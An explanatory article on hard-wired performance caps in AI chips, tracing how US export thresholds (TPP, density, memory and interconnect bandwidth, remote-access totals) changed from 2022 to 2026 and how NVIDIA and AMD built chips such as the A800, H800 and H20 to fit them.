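# Fixed Limits in AI Chips and Changing Export Thresholds

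## What a fixed chip limit is and how it can go out of date

In November 2022 the chip designer NVIDIA began offering Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 processor for artificial intelligence (AI). The A800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 600 for the A100. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* traced the cut to new US export rules, which used 600 GB/s as a threshold. About a year later the US government removed the data-transfer speed threshold from those rules, but the A800s that customers already had kept their lower speed.

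A fixed limit is a numeric cap, such as the A800's link speed, that the maker sets at manufacture and that software cannot raise afterwards. An updatable limit sits in firmware, a driver or a licence key, and an authorised party can change it after the sale. An export threshold is the number in an export rule at or above which a chip needs a government licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the American thresholds and revises them often. After the 2023 revision, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, reported that the Biden administration expected to need an update every year. Because a fixed limit cannot be updated to match, it may outlast the rule that prompted it.

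### What the chips do, and which speeds matter

An AI accelerator is a processor designed to multiply pairs of numbers and add the products to a running total, an enormous number of times. A neural network stores what it has learned as a very large collection of numbers called weights, and running the network consists mostly of multiplying inputs by weights and summing the results. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 528 specialised units for this work, according to NVIDIA's whitepaper.

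Training means adjusting the weights, step by step, until the network's outputs improve. One chip is rarely enough. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, while a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Training needs still more memory for the corrections and other records it keeps for every weight. Even a model that fitted on a single chip would take far too long to train on it. Developers therefore split the model into slices held on different chips, and copy each slice onto other chips that process different batches of data. At each step the chips have to pass partial results to one another and combine their corrections.

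An AI system's performance depends on the speed of its computing, memory and networking, and any of the three can be the bottleneck. SIA (2025), the American semiconductor industry's trade association, describes them as the backbone of AI systems.

A chip's computing rate is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. The H100's maximum rate is about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which it reaches only if data arrives on time.

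Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its own memory (DRAM). NVIDIA's datasheet gives 3,350 GB/s for the faster version of the H100. Dividing the chip's arithmetic rate by its memory bandwidth shows that it must perform about 295 operations on every byte it fetches to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training can often reach this ratio because each weight fetched is used for many examples at once. Writing text for a single user usually can't, because the ordinary method reads all the active weights again for each new word or word fragment. Reading 80 gigabytes takes about 24 thousandths of a second, so a model whose active weights filled the memory would produce at most 42 fragments a second for that user, however fast the chip's arithmetic.

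Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. In NVIDIA's eight-chip H100 servers, any two chips can communicate at 900 GB/s. Slow links can leave chips idle while they wait for data. Cutting bandwidth from 600 to 400 GB/s makes a transfer take 50% longer, but it may slow training by much less, because good software runs some transfers during the next calculation.

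BIS defines the two bandwidths in the Federal Register (2026). Interconnect bandwidth covers traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, including the connection to the host computer but excluding links to other chips in the same package. By this definition, an H100 has roughly 1,030 GB/s, because the host connection adds about 128 GB/s to the 900. Any traffic to DRAM that isn't counted as interconnect bandwidth must be counted as memory bandwidth, so a designer cannot exclude it from both.

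### How a maker sets a limit, and who can undo it

Chipmakers were disabling parts of their chips long before export rules gave them another reason to do so. Manufacturing leaves defects, but a large chip with one bad region still mostly works. *Defective Chip Processing Method* (2022), a patent application, describes "floorsweeping," in which the maker turns off the defective part and sells the chip as a lower grade. The H100 is trimmed in a similar way. Its full design has 144 processing blocks, and the versions on sale have 132 or 114. Companies also disable working parts when they want a cheaper model. 3DTested's *AMD details how it built a product line up* describes how AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in graphics chips, disables whole sections either because of defects or to reach a lower performance target, and can fuse off memory controllers one at a time.

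The fuse is an eFuse, a tiny strip of conducting material on the chip. During testing, the maker sends a current through it that permanently changes its resistance, which the chip reads as a zero or a one. A bank of eFuses can record which processing blocks and links stay off. Once the maker has blown the eFuses, neither the owner nor the maker can restore them with software.

TechPowerUp (2025) reported that a buyer found a graphics card had eight fewer rendering units than listed in its specification. Reinstalling the driver and switching between the card's two built-in firmware versions did not restore them. This was a product defect, not an export cap, but it is consistent with a setting that the owner's software cannot change.

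The permanence of fuses has two qualifications. First, an intact fuse can still be blown later, so a maker who left spare ones could tighten a limit in the field, though not loosen it this way. Second, whether software can bypass a fuse depends on how the chip uses it. Software can't bypass a fuse that directly controls the hardware that switches a link on, but if firmware reads the fuse and then decides what to do, anyone able to replace the firmware can make the chip ignore the fuse.

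A maker can also leave connections out of the package or the board. The full H100 design has room for six stacks of memory, but the standard products have five. The H100's links to other chips run at 900 GB/s in the server module and 600 GB/s in the plug-in card, where an optional bridge joins two cards. Software cannot restore a missing connection, so someone would have to rebuild the package or the board, which is conceivable for a few chips in a laboratory but much less so for a data centre's worth.

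A cap is easiest to change when it is a number in firmware, the code that runs closest to the hardware, or in a driver, the program on the host computer that operates the chip. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, points out that firmware updates can add restrictions without physical redesign. Updates can also remove restrictions. This power normally belongs to the maker, which holds the cryptographic key that marks an update as genuine, or to a regulator working through the maker.

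Preventing the owner from bypassing a limit requires more protection. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposes firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. According to the paper, the chip must verify that its firmware is authentic, block a return to older versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Even with all three features, the scheme remains open to physical attacks. A cap in a driver is weaker still because the driver runs on a computer that the owner controls.

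An NVIDIA spokesperson said the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the government's test, according to AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban*. If that is right, the cap was more than a driver setting, and could have been enforced with fuses, missing connections, or both.

### The two formulas in the export rules

Since 2023 BIS has relied mainly on two numbers to decide which chips need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) defines total processing performance (TPP) as follows, adding up the result over all the processing units on the chip:

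```
TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation
```

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions. The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so "2 × MacTOPS" is usually the figure on the datasheet. Multiplying by bit length makes speeds at different bit lengths comparable, since a chip can typically do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

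For the H100, the datasheet's headline figure is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping some multiplications by zero, and NVIDIA (2024) notes that the specifications are half as large without it. BIS counts the value without sparsity:

```
989.5 × 16 = 15,832
```

With 8-bit numbers the rate doubles to 1,979, the bit length halves, and the TPP is again 15,832. If the results differ, the highest one counts. The main threshold in the 2023 rule was 4,800, and the H100's TPP was more than three times that.

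Performance density divides that result by the chip's size:

```
performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area (mm²)
15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.45
```

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area covers every logic die made with non-planar transistors, which CSET says typically means the 16-nanometre generation or later. It includes on-chip caches but not separate memory stacks.

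BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. If the H100 design were cut into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.45 because its area would also be a quarter of the original. The 2023 rule would cover these chips, because it applied to any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

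Unlike making the chip smaller, switching units off lowers the density as well as the TPP, because the die area stays the same. The plug-in version of the H100, with 114 active blocks and a lower power budget, reaches 756.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 12,104 and a density of about 14.9 on the same 814 square millimetres. With only 40 of the server version's 132 blocks running and the clock speed unchanged, the TPP would be 4,798 and the density 5.89, just under both numbers. Such a chip would still have fallen into a lower tier of the 2023 rule, with a notification requirement for sales to China. Since inactive silicon counts fully toward the die area, a designer could also reduce the density by adding area that does nothing.

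The formulas apply to the chip as it is when exported, so fuses matter legally. CSET notes that a single unpackaged die may have a higher TPP than the finished product, because makers often cut performance during test and packaging. Neither formula includes memory or interconnect bandwidth, so two chips with the same TPP and density can differ considerably in how useful they are for training.

### Shipment and use

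An export threshold applies mainly when a chip is moved or changes hands. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the American regime as a restriction on the sale and transfer of advanced chips to designated jurisdictions. If BIS lowers a threshold, it can stop future shipments, but the installed base, meaning the chips already delivered and in use, runs as fast as before. A fixed limit caps a chip's performance for as long as the chip is in use, even if the rules change, but it doesn't restrict who may buy the chip.

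BIS now has some control over what happens to chips after delivery. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, likewise describes the rule as tightening scrutiny of third-party data centres abroad. However, the rule depends on who is using the chips and does not change how fast they run.

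### Too loose, too tight, or on the wrong quantity

A maker has to choose a cap well before anyone knows which rules will apply during the chip's working life. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes a related point, that research on chip-based safeguards cannot be purely reactive because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. The chosen cap can then turn out to be wrong in several ways.

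A fixed chip limit becomes too loose when the government decides that chips it once allowed are too capable and tightens the rules. In 2023 BIS concluded that some chips outside its earlier controls offered "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models. A limit can also become too loose without a change in the law, because software improves. Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of AI capability that a given amount of computation yields, and effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the gain in that efficiency since some reference date. If, for illustration, efficiency doubled every year, then after three years a limited chip would do the work of eight such chips running the old methods.

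A fixed limit can also become stricter than necessary when the rules relax. In January 2026 BIS moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for certain exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. An uncapped H100 falls under both figures. A chip that its maker had capped at a TPP just under 4,800 would have less than a quarter of the computing rate that BIS was now willing to consider. Applicants still need a licence and have to meet a long list of conditions. But a new buyer might lawfully obtain performance that the owner of the capped chip has lost and can't recover, even with a licence. The loss matters less if the owner can buy replacements.

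Finally, a cap may apply to a quantity that the rule no longer measures. This happened to the A800, whose slower links had kept it under one test until BIS replaced that test with others based on computing rate and die area. The January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the criteria. Under that rule, an applicant must still report a chip's interconnect bandwidth, and an independent laboratory must confirm it, but the rule sets no limit on it. A cap on links therefore now gives the seller little or no legal benefit. Slow links may still hamper large training runs, however, which was the government's aim in the original test.

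### Distance and denial

Whether this counts as failure depends on the cap's purpose. The cap may be meant to keep a rival some distance behind the frontier, or to deny it a particular capability outright, such as a model that can help design a weapon. BIS has cited both aims. In its 2023 rule, it described control of advanced chips as critical for preventing or limiting the development of weapons of mass destruction, and also mentioned maintaining American technological leadership. The January 2026 rule is based on the need to maintain "technological superiority".

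The two purposes respond differently to progress in software. Suppose a buyer has *n* capped chips, each with computing rate *c*, and a leading developer has *N* chips with rate *C*. Let *a* be the gain in algorithmic efficiency, and suppose that both can use the same methods. Then:

```
buyer's effective compute     = n × c × a
leader's effective compute    = N × C × a
ratio of buyer to leader      = (n × c) ÷ (N × C)
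```

The efficiency term *a* cancels out of the ratio, so if the aim is distance, better algorithms do not by themselves weaken the cap. As new generations of chips raise *C*, a fixed *c* leaves the buyer further behind. If the aim is denial, only the buyer's own effective compute matters. It rises with every improvement in *a* and will eventually cross the level the dangerous capability requires.

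The calculation leaves out two things. First, a cap on each chip does not limit *n*, so a buyer with enough money, electricity and supply can make up for slow chips by using more of them, at least until the links between them become the constraint. Second, *a* may differ between the two sides. A leader that keeps its methods secret widens the gap, while a buyer forced to work with slow links may find methods that need less communication and so gain more from software than the leader does.

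*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that efficiency gains let developers reach a given capability with less and less computing. It argues that an international scheme will probably need to govern only the moving frontier, without defending static capability limits indefinitely. That is reasonable if the most serious dangers always come from the most advanced models. It is much less reassuring if a danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model appears.

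## How US export thresholds changed from 2022 to 2026

The American thresholds for AI chips began with letters to individual companies. On 26 August 2022 the US government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell the A100, and the forthcoming H100, to China or Russia. NVIDIA disclosed the requirement in a securities filing and reported that it also covered any later NVIDIA chip whose computing rate and chip-to-chip data rate were both roughly equal to or higher than the A100's. Six weeks later BIS issued a rule that turned this description into numerical thresholds and applied them to every exporter. Since then the government has changed the thresholds, or the quantities they apply to, in five main steps.

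| Date | Quantity measured | Number | Reason the government gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Interconnect bandwidth and computing rate together | 600 GB/s and 4,800 | China's military modernisation and surveillance |
| 17 October 2023 | TPP, alone or with performance density | 4,800; or 1,600 with a density of 5.92; plus a lower tier | Chips under the old line were "nearly comparable" for training |
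| 15 January 2025 (never enforced) | Total TPP shipped to a country or buyer | 790 million per country to the end of 2027, for most countries | Diversion of chips, and control over where the most advanced AI is built |
| 9 April 2025 (letters) | Memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or their sum | Reportedly 1,400, 1,100 and 1,700 GB/s | Risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
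| 15 January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth together | Below 21,000 and below 6,500 GB/s, for case-by-case review | American technological superiority |
| 19 November 2026 | Total TPP that a data centre provides to companies based in China and other listed countries | More than 12,000,000 | Use of foreign data centres to get around the chip controls |

### The same 4,800 with a different effect

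Under the first rule, a chip needed a licence for China only if it reached two limits at once. The second rule dropped one of them:

```
October 2022:  interconnect ≥ 600 GB/s  AND  computing rate ≥ 4,800
October 2023:  TPP ≥ 4,800  OR  (TPP ≥ 1,600 AND density ≥ 5.92)
```

The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives 4,992. Its links run at 600 GB/s. Both limits in the 2022 rule were therefore at or just below the A100's specifications. Because the rule covered only chips that reached both limits, NVIDIA could get under either one, choosing the reduction that hurt its customers less. For the A800, it reduced the link speed and left the computing rate unchanged.

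A year later, BIS kept the computing threshold at 4,800 but removed the condition on links. The rule then covered the A800, whose computing rate of 4,992 was already above the threshold. Exporting an A800 to China required no licence in September 2023 but did by the end of the year.

Part of the 2023 change corrected how chip performance was measured, rather than reflecting a new view of which chips were dangerous. Companies had complained that the 2022 rule counted "operations" without defining the word, and that the industry had no consistent definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) agreed that the calculation was ambiguous and replaced it with total processing performance (TPP), which it developed with a technical advisory committee drawn partly from industry.

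In the 2023 document, BIS replaced the entire paragraph that had contained the transfer rate between chips, and the new paragraph tests only TPP and density. But in the same document, BIS told a commenter who had asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate that it was keeping that parameter. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

BIS added a second tier below the main threshold. It covered data-centre chips with either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Some exporters could ship these chips after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer. A designer who wanted to avoid the rule altogether now had to meet several conditions at once, whereas one had been enough in 2022.

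Companies had asked for longer notice of new rules. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile, and it allowed 30 days for most of the 2023 rule. But on 23 October 2023, six days after the rule came out, the government told NVIDIA that the requirement for data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more applied immediately. A chipmaker may therefore learn of a new threshold when it already has finished chips in stock.

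### Totals, memory and private letters

The 2024 changes kept the 4,800 TPP threshold and added other controls. In April, BIS revised and clarified the October 2023 rules without changing the main thresholds. In December, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor. Most AI accelerators depend on HBM. The controls covered HBM sold as a separate component with a bandwidth of more than two gigabytes per second per square millimetre of the stack. This kept Chinese chipmakers from buying the part, but a finished accelerator with high memory bandwidth could still be exported to China if its TPP and performance density were low enough.

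In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have applied to almost the whole world. It kept the definition of a controlled chip and added limits on how many a country could receive. Most countries could have received 790 million TPP in total through the end of 2027, or about 49,900 H100s, not counting orders of up to 26.9 million TPP (about 1,700 H100s) per buyer per year. In the terms used earlier, the rule limited *n* × *c*, not just *c* as a cap on the individual chip does. It also put controls on the weights of certain advanced AI models.

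The rule never took effect in practice. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, this left companies unsure whether some parts still applied, particularly those that codified earlier BIS guidance. Manufacturers trying to build to the rules in that period also faced an unpublished threshold that the government enforced from April.

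BIS set that second threshold in letters to companies, which can require a licence for a particular product and need not be published. On 9 April 2025 the government told NVIDIA that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule. NVIDIA reported in its filing that the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth, or a combination of the two. AMD received a similar notice about its MI308. The threshold did not use TPP or density, and the H20 was still within the published rule on both measures.

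The filing contained no figures. The *Financial Times* reported that month that Intel had told its Chinese customers that its chips would now need a licence if they had at least 1,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth, 1,100 GB/s of input and output, or 1,700 GB/s of the two combined. If those numbers are right, the H20 failed because of its memory, which runs at about 4,000 GB/s. Its links, at 900 GB/s plus about 128 GB/s for the host connection, are slightly under the 1,100 GB/s limit. Interconnect bandwidth had left the criteria in 2023 and returned in 2025 with a threshold nearly twice as high. But the new threshold was stricter in one respect, because it applied even to chips that were slow at arithmetic.

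The reported figures come from two people who told a newspaper about a message from one company. The figures are consistent with NVIDIA's description of its own letter, but the other companies' letters may have differed.

In July 2025, soon after the letters, NVIDIA announced that the government had assured it that licences for the H20 would be granted. The licence requirement and the threshold remained, but applications that would probably have been refused were now likely to be approved.

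### A higher line, for chips already on sale

President Trump announced in December 2025 that he would let NVIDIA sell the H200, a faster chip in the same family as the H20, to approved customers in China. The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented the decision through the case-by-case review already described, for chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

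Data-centre chips still need a licence at a TPP of 4,800. The 21,000 threshold only affects how officials treat the application. BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of approval.

BIS again seems to have started from products. The text names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of eligible chips. The H200 has the same computing rate as the server version of the H100, so its TPP is 15,832. The MI325X performs about 1,307 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which makes its TPP roughly 20,900, and 21,000 is the next round number up. BIS explained the change by the need to keep America's technological lead and protect American supply, but it gave no calculation deriving 21,000 from a level of AI capability or a military use. The number may still be reasonable, but the document gives no basis for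 deciding when to change it, except the arrival of new products.

To qualify under the 2026 review policy, a chip had to be on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so a company cannot export a slower model designed and sold solely for China. Applicants must also explain any changes to a model's specifications since its launch, and a laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment. Makers could benefit under the 2022 and 2023 rules by building a special version with lower limits, but the 2026 policy benefits only ordinary products that happen to fall under the threshold.

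BIS did not extend the policy to everyone. A Chinese company that wants the same chips for a subsidiary in another country, such as Malaysia, still faces a presumption of denial, as does anyone who re-exports them to China from a third country. Uncertainty about such subsidiaries persisted into the spring. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that BIS confirmed on 31 May that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, wherever the subsidiary is. The statement did not change any numerical thresholds, and officials disagreed about whether there had ever been a gap to close.

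### Reaching chips that are already installed

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could often rent one. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that this was because BIS had issued an opinion in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and had confirmed that view in 2014. A commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that Chinese users could send their work to machines in other countries, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was considering what to do.

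BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the supplier knows that the centre will provide a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A licence is necessary above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the sum of the TPP of the chips involved. For the H200 that works out as follows:

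```
12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96
```

It takes 758 H200s to exceed the threshold, or about 95 servers with eight chips each, which is a small installation by the standards of companies that train leading models. Each A800 adds 4,992 to the total, so it would take 2,404 of them. The control covers chips in both tiers of the 2023 rule, so a chip too slow for either tier does not need a licence under this control.

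The total covers a single data centre or several "linked" ones, meaning sites networked to share work and data as one system. Without the provision on linked sites, an operator could stay below the threshold by keeping 700 H200s in each of ten buildings. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and suggests that the industry send BIS comments on the threshold and on how BIS calculates the total. A customer could still rent smaller amounts of computing power from unconnected providers. This would work better for answering users' questions, which many separate machines can do in parallel, than for training one large model.

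The rule applies to chips that are already installed because US export law covers more than shipments. A change in an item's use or user within a country can count as a "transfer", which can require a licence. Suppose a data centre in Thailand installs 2,000 H200s for local customers and later rents most of them to a company from Shanghai. The chips stay in Thailand, but their use has changed, so under the new rule the centre's owner or operator needs a licence, even if the owner had no part in the original purchase. In 2023, a commenter described the same difficulty with supercomputers, saying that a buyer's statement about the intended use is only true on the day it is signed and that the buyer can expand the machine afterwards.

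Data centres already serving such customers got 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". Because the government's leverage over these operators comes from restricting future chip purchases, it is strongest over those that plan to keep growing and weaker over those that never intend to buy from America again. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the government's assertions about earlier arrangements of this kind contestable, so courts may have to decide how far back the control applies.

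The November rule doesn't alter the chips themselves, so BIS can raise or lower the 12,000,000 threshold for every installed chip at once by publishing a new number. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online shop, whereas slow links or a low computing rate would restrict both a shop and a weapons laboratory. A fuse works even if the chip's owner is dishonest, but the November rule depends on data-centre operators identifying their customers and those customers' ultimate owners, and on officials detecting operators who don't.

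The rule also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule and added a licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement for these countries if they file monthly reports.

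The rule's authorship was also unusual, so anyone predicting the next threshold now has to predict which part of the government will choose it. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Three years earlier, BIS had settled the definition of TPP in discussions with its own technical committees.

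The November rule was still the latest change on 3 December, when Gonzalez (2026) covered it in *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries*. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Like the 2022 rule, which BIS rewrote after a year of comments, it is an interim final rule.

### How often the thresholds changed, and in what way

The six entries in the table are roughly twelve, fifteen, three, nine and ten months apart, an average of just under ten. Leaving out the AI Diffusion Rule, because nobody enforced it, raises the average to about twelve, which matches the yearly update that the Biden administration had led people to expect. If the count also includes the clarifications of April 2024, the memory controls, a rule for chip factories in January 2025, the rescission announcement and the guidance of May 2026, the government acted ten times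 in the 49 months after October 2022, or about once every five months. Five or ten events under two administrations are too few to predict the next gap, but they make it very unlikely that a chip will spend several years in service under the rules that applied when it was designed.

The size of the numbers turns out to have changed less than one might expect. The 4,800 from October 2022 still marks the point at which a data-centre chip needs a licence for China whatever its density. The changes lay mostly in which quantities counted:

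| Step | Quantity | Direction for China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Interconnect out, density in | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Totals per country added, never enforced | Little change, since China already faced denial |
| April 2025 | Memory bandwidth in, interconnect back | Tighter |
| January 2026 | TPP and memory bandwidth decide the type of review; exporters only report interconnect | Looser |
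| November 2026 | Total TPP in use by Chinese-headquartered companies | Tighter |

Memory bandwidth is the clearest example of a changed threshold. A chip with more than 1,400 GB/s reportedly needed a licence after April 2025, and nine months later BIS was prepared to consider licensing chips with up to 6,500 GB/s. The two figures have different legal effects, however, since the first determined whether a chip needed a licence and the second determined whether BIS would consider granting one.

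The treatment of interconnect bandwidth has changed the most. It was a criterion in 2022, was dropped in 2023, returned in the 2025 letters, and has no limit in the 2026 review policy. If a maker had fixed a chip's link speed in 2022, that limit would have matched the rules for a year and then been out of date for eighteen months. After that, whether it matched would have depended on the contents of a letter. An adjustable link speed would have helped only in part. When the government began using memory bandwidth as a criterion, the chip would also have needed an adjustable limit on memory bandwidth, which its designers would have had to include from the start.

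The controls have grown from single chips to cover memory, factories and rented computing, which fits Morrison Foerster's description of a long-term expansion with interruptions. The description fits the treatment of individual chips less well. Between late 2023 and the end of 2025, an application to send an H200 to China would have met a presumption of denial, but from January 2026 it might succeed. Ten months later, the government tightened the rules again, for a different route to the same chips. Within about two years, a capped chip could therefore have become too fast for the rules and then slower than it needed to be to comply.

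This record shows what officials did and the reasons they gave, but it cannot show whether 4,800 or 21,000 was the right threshold for its purpose. A government may move a threshold because chips under it proved dangerous, because a company lobbied well, or because it wanted something in trade talks, and the published reason may be the same in each case. The 2023 finding that some uncontrolled chips were "nearly comparable" for training is the most specific claim in the record, and engineers can check it by measurement.

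### Attempts to make the changes predictable

The idea of a threshold designed to move predates these rules. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the earlier American policy of a "sliding scale", which kept the country a couple of generations ahead, was no longer enough, and that the new aim was as large a lead as possible. Keeping the threshold fixed while American chips improve would serve that aim. In 2023, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security committed to reviewing the controls regularly and acknowledged that numerical parameters might need re-evaluation over time, though it set no date for a review and no formula for revising the parameters.

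One threshold in the chip rules rises on a set schedule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories that make and package chips for other companies to presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled AI chip unless they can show otherwise. One way to do so is to show that the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up the circuits, is within a limit. The initial limit was 30 billion. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

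A designer reading that text in 2025 could know the limit for a chip due out four years later, which is true of none of the other thresholds. The limit rises by only a third over those four years, from 30 to 40 billion transistors, and an H100 already has 80 billion. The schedule can be simple because it only has to separate ordinary chips from AI chips, and the gap between the two is wide. To set a schedule for the AI chips themselves, regulators would have to forecast how fast the frontier moves. Publishing a schedule also doesn't stop regulators from changing the rules later. The November 2026 rule, for example, narrowed the ways designers from certain countries can overcome the same presumption.

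In August 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for a "rolling technical threshold" in a letter to the commerce secretary. The United States would let China buy chips only slightly better than those Chinese companies could already make in large numbers, and the threshold would rise as Chinese production improved. He also wanted to limit China's total AI computing power to about a tenth of America's.

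The rolling line is meant to avoid both banning chips China can make for itself, which achieves little, and selling it much better ones, which gives away an advantage. It brings back the sliding scale but measures from what Chinese factories can produce instead of from the American frontier. This is hard to apply because somebody has to establish what those factories can produce "en masse". Output depends on the share of working chips in each batch, which companies keep secret. Chinese firms would have a reason to exaggerate their output, and American sellers would have a reason to believe them. The limit of one tenth would be even harder to apply because it requires an estimate of every AI chip in both countries.

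Other members of Congress have tried to fix the threshold by law. In December 2025, Senators Pete Ricketts and Chris Coons introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would require the Commerce Department, for 30 months, to refuse licences for any AI chip more advanced than those it then allowed China to buy. The AI OVERWATCH Act, from the Republican congressman Brian Mast, would let Congress block individual chip sales, much as it can with weapons. Neither bill was law when BIS relaxed its review policy on 15 January 2026. Six days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2, a sign of how little agreement there was on the new threshold.

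Under a rolling threshold that rises with Chinese production, a chip with a fixed cap set at the threshold on the day of sale will be below it a year later, when newer chips with higher performance can be sold legally. A freeze suits a fixed cap better while it lasts. A chip sold in the first month of a 30-month freeze would match the threshold for two and a half years, but one sold in the last month might match it for only a few weeks.

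## Chips built to fit a threshold, and what happened when it moved

A new AI processor takes years to design, but NVIDIA had a chip for the first American thresholds within weeks. Evenden's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer Chip For Chinese Market* quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson as saying that the A800 "went into production in Q3" of 2022, and BIS published the rule on 7 October. NVIDIA must therefore have cut down the A100 it was already making, probably prompted by the letter it had received in August. NVIDIA made more cut-down chips as the rules changed, and AMD did the same at least once.

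### Slower links: the A800 and H800

The A100 has twelve links to other chips, each carrying 50 GB/s. The A800 uses eight. The H100 has eighteen links of the same speed, and the H800, which NVIDIA introduced in March 2023, also uses eight. The connection to the host computer counts towards the total as well:

```
A800:  8 × 50 + 64   =  464 GB/s
H800:  8 × 50 + 128  =  528 GB/s
threshold:              600 GB/s
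```

NVIDIA could have kept more links on the A800 and stayed within the rule, since ten would have given it a total of 564 GB/s. HotHardware wondered whether NVIDIA had left room to sell a 500 GB/s version the following year, but no such version appeared before the rule changed.

Both chips kept the full computing rate for AI work, because staying under one of the 2022 rule's two limits was enough. But NVIDIA cut the H800's rate for 64-bit arithmetic from 34 trillion operations per second to about one trillion. Scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, which AI models mostly don't, so the company may have made this cut because of the separate controls on supercomputers.

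### Slower arithmetic: the H20, MI308 and RTX 4090D

After October 2023, slow links no longer exempted a chip from the export rule. NVIDIA built its next chip for China, the H20, with the same silicon as the H100. It restored the links to 900 GB/s and reduced the chip's computing speed instead. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 85% fewer than the H100.

```
TPP      =  148 × 16     =  2,368
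density  =  2,368 ÷ 814  =  2.91
```

To avoid even the notification requirement, the H20 had to stay under two limits. Because its density was above 1.6, its TPP had to be below 2,400, and because its TPP was above 1,600, its density had to be below 3.2. Its TPP was 32 points under the limit. Its density was under the limit because its die is large. At the same computing rate, a die smaller than 740 square millimetres would have had a density above 3.2.

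NVIDIA also gave the H20 more memory and higher bandwidth than the standard H100, with 96 gigabytes at 4,000 GB/s compared with 80 gigabytes at 3,350 GB/s. The 2023 rule's limits did not include memory capacity or bandwidth. The H20 needs only 37 operations per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy, compared with 295 for the H100, so it is poorly suited to training but well suited to generating text for a single user.

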